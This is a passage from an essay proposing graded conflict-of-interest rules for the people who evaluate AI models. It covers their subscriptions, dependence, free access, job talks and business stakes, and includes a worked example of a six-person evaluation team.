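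The register has no entry for the products he used. Such registers cover the department's appointees and board members, so an outsider would learn little from them about the staff who run the tests. The UK government's terms for one adviser come closer to covering personal use. He had to withdraw from any matter in which he had a financial interest, and from others where a non-financial interest "might suggest a danger of bias". Heavy dependence on a model could fall under that wording.

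The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation is now the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. No policy on its staff's use of models seems to be public. This may mean little, because ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) reported that the centre had no permanent leader and had stopped publishing its research. Its staff had also begun reporting informally to a White House office, according to PBS News' *AP sources* (2026). The centre is part of the Commerce Department, however, so federal rules on gifts and impartiality apply to it, and these are more detailed than most private evaluators' policies.

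The European AI Office is part of the European Commission, whose *Guidelines for Staff on the Use of Online Available Generative Artificial Intelligence* are meant to help employees assess the risks of public AI tools and use them safely. After campaigners found a ChatGPT link in one of the Commission's official replies, a spokesperson told the Irish broadcaster RTÉ that the Commission also has its own GPT tool. The AI Office does not appear to have published anything that treats employees' use of a model it assesses as a possible conflict of interest.

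The European Commission has a firmer rule for its outside advisers. Its *Independence, impartiality and objectivity* (2025) bars members of the scientific panel from working for an AI provider, or having a contract with one, if this could affect their independence. A subscription is a contract, so the rule would cover one that could affect a member's independence. Few people would think a $20 plan does, but an expert whose start-up buys large amounts of model access would be a closer case.

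### Officials' chatbot records

Outsiders in Britain can sometimes find out how an official uses AI by requesting the records. Freedom of information law covers the prompts that public employees write for work and the answers they receive, according to *Freedom of Information (FOI) and Artificial Intelligence*, guidance from the ICO, the UK's information regulator. If the tool keeps old conversations, the authority must search it. New Scientist used this law to obtain Peter Kyle's official ChatGPT history. London Freelance Branch then asked, in *What’s been advising government on ‘AI’ policy?*, whether he should have declared a conflict of interest before consulting ChatGPT on AI adoption.

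Later requests were less successful. In its *Response* (2025) to a request about four other ministers, the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology confirmed that it held relevant information but refused to release it, because separating out the exempt material would be too great a burden. On the same day, it told another applicant that its other ministers had not used ChatGPT officially. Both answers may be correct, since the refused request also covered other AI systems. The department also refused a request for its employees' chatbot records that day.

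Mishcon de Reya's *UK Government use of AI* (2025) reports that departments said they kept no record of what civil servants typed into Redbox, a government chatbot. Even where records exist, it would be hard to connect a conversation with a particular evaluator if the department withheld the names of officials below the senior civil service, as it has when answering other requests. These laws also apply only to public bodies, so they would not give access to the files of a private evaluation group.

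Access logs are a less intrusive way to check how often someone uses a product, because they don't reveal what she asked. *Scottish Ministers usage of ChatGPT* reports that the Scottish Government checked six months of logs and found that ministers had made no requests to ChatGPT from its devices. Such logs don't cover use on her own phone, and they can't show how hard she would find it to stop using the product.

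### A graded rule

The proposed rule applies in full when a verdict could lead to a product being delayed, restricted or withdrawn. Before the evaluation starts, everyone who can influence the report declares what they receive from the developer and what they pay for it. They name the AI product they would find hardest to replace and estimate how many working days switching would take. They also declare shares, discussions about jobs and any business that relies on the model, including those of their close family. Someone outside the project then decides what role each person can have in the evaluation and records the reasons.

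| Stake | Response | Closest precedent |
|---|---|---|
| Use at the public price, replaceable within five working days | No action | Routine consumer transactions |
| Use that would take longer to replace | Disclosure in the report | The official who tests her best friend's engine |
| Free access beyond what the tests need | Payment at list price | Market value in the gift rules; Consumer Reports |
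| Heavy dependence in someone who interprets results | A second reader who uses another product | Extra review of the conflicted tax auditor |
| Heavy dependence in someone who grades outputs | Blind grading | Drug trials that hide who received which treatment |
| Shares, job talks or a business built on the model | Recusal from the whole evaluation | 18 U.S.C. § 208, the conflict law for federal officials |

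Requiring no action for ordinary use avoids declarations that readers would ignore. The five-day limit is arbitrary, though, and an evaluator can cross it without noticing as she gradually adds shortcuts. Asking evaluators about their use again before each evaluation would catch some of these cases.

Disclosure of heavy dependence should estimate how many days losing the model would delay the person's work, since "uses the model daily" would describe nearly everyone. But the programmers in METR's study were wrong about whether AI had saved them time, and people may be no better at estimating the delay from losing it. The organisation could ask a heavy user to work with another product for a week. Her work would be slower that week, but she may also learn that she can manage without the first product.

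If an evaluator pays list price for the tokens its staff use, they are no longer a gift, but the staff still depend on them. If 30 staff each used $500 of tokens a month outside testing, the bill would be $180,000 a year, which a small nonprofit might prefer to spend on another researcher. The nonprofit would also be paying the company it evaluates, although it could stop being a customer. The developer can continue to provide free tokens for testing if it promises in writing to supply them regardless of what the evaluator finds. A pooled fund could pay for both staff use and testing.

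The second reader may be biased too. If she has used a rival product for two years, she may find the model clumsy because she doesn't know how to use it, or she may enjoy seeing it fail. She should also declare which product she uses, for the same reason the FTC gives reviewers who criticise a sponsor's competitor. Both readers could then grade a sample of outputs from both products. If the first reader scored the model under test a point above the rival on average, and the second scored them equally, the organisation would know that their preferences differ, but not which reader is right. It could then ask someone who uses neither product.

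A second reader also doubles the work if she reads everything. With 1,000 transcripts, she might instead read the 50 that matter most to the risk rating and a random 100 of the rest, which is 15% of the total.

Blind grading means removing the developer's name and mixing in outputs from other models. This takes little work for short answers. Regular users may still recognise the model from its style, and rewriting the outputs to disguise that style could remove the evasive phrase the grader is supposed to notice. Blinding also doesn't work for the person who ran the tests, because she knows which model she was testing, or for anyone interviewing the developer's staff.

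Recusal loses the most expertise because it covers the whole evaluation, including informal discussion. Before leaving, the recused person could still write down facts that only she knows. Shareholders can avoid recusal by selling early, and Hogarth's fixed price is a good model for shares that have no public market. Job talks are easier to hide than shares, so the evaluation group could ask the developer to report any approach it makes to the group's staff. Business use is the hardest to separate from personal use. A weekend project that earns nothing is closer to personal use, but one that provides a tenth of someone's income clearly is not personal.

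### Six people assess one model

Suppose a team of six has to advise whether a developer may release a new model. Under the developer's policy, a high risk rating would delay the release by months and could lead to restrictions on the current version.

The biologist pays $20 a month for the developer's chatbot and uses it for recipes and letters. She could switch to a competitor in an afternoon, so the rule doesn't require her to do anything.

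The engineer has spent two years building the team's testing software around the developer's current model, and estimates that moving it to another model would take her about 60 working days. Nobody else can run the tests in time, so she runs them and explains the results. The report discloses her estimate, a second reader checks her interpretation, and she takes no part in the final rating. Her employer should also pay to make the software work with other models, or it will face the same problem next year.

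Two years ago, the developer gave the statistician a free account for unrelated research. At the list price of $400 a month, she has received $9,600 of access. The team's employer starts paying for the account, and she stays on the team. The report mentions the past gift because $9,600 is enough for some readers to care. The FTC's advice suggests that readers soon stop caring about a free $60 game but not about a free car.

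The security tester uses a rival's product all day and thinks poorly of this developer's. She is a useful second reader for the engineer's work, as long as the report names the product she uses and she doesn't set the rating alone.

The policy analyst is discussing a job with the developer. She leaves the evaluation at once, even though she has received no offer and may not get one. Replacing her is inconvenient, but the team could find her knowledge elsewhere.

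The team leader owns a small company whose only product runs on the developer's model and provides a third of her income. A delay might not hurt her, but restrictions on the current version could. She also has the most discretion over the report. She hands over her notes and leaves, and the biologist takes charge with a new analyst from another organisation.

The team has lost two of its six members, and the engineer has a smaller role. If the task had been to score the model on a mathematics benchmark that anyone could rerun, the engineer could have done all her usual work. The analyst and the team leader would still have had to leave the team, because they have an interest in the developer's success and a high score might serve it.

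People who hold the four positions would agree about the biologist and disagree about most of the others.

| Team member | Remove people with a stake | Ordinary use is harmless | Disclose and manage | Change who pays and selects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biologist | Stays | Stays | Stays | Stays |
| Engineer | Leaves | Stays in full role | Discloses; a colleague checks her work | Stays; outside money makes the software portable |
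| Statistician | Leaves unless she gives up the account | Stays if she pays like other customers | Keeps the account and discloses it | Stays; a fund buys the access |
| Security tester | Stays | Stays | Discloses her preference | Stays |
| Policy analyst | Leaves | Leaves | Discloses; may keep a limited role | Leaves; the developer may not recruit from the team |
| Team leader | Leaves | Leaves | Discloses; gives up the rating | Leaves; an outside body appoints her successor |

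These positions disagree most about the engineer. Someone who favours removal would point out that she runs the tests, so a second reader sees only what she chose to record. This is a weakness of the graded rule, though having a colleague rerun a few tests would partly address it. A defender of ordinary use would say that she is doing what every competent engineer does, and that the restriction punishes her for being good at her job. But most engineers, unlike her, would not lose three months of work because of their own verdict.

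The policy analyst's case would probably cause the longest argument. A manager who favours disclosure could cite how METR handled its own evaluator's job talks. The graded rule is closer to § 208, which requires an official in job talks to have a waiver or an exemption even if nobody else could run a particular test.

Advocates of structural change might accept all six decisions and still distrust the report. If the developer chose the team's employer and can refuse it access next time, everyone on the team, including the biologist, has a reason to be lenient that is unrelated to her $20 subscription. These advocates would want to read the contract between the two organisations before asking team members which chatbots they use.
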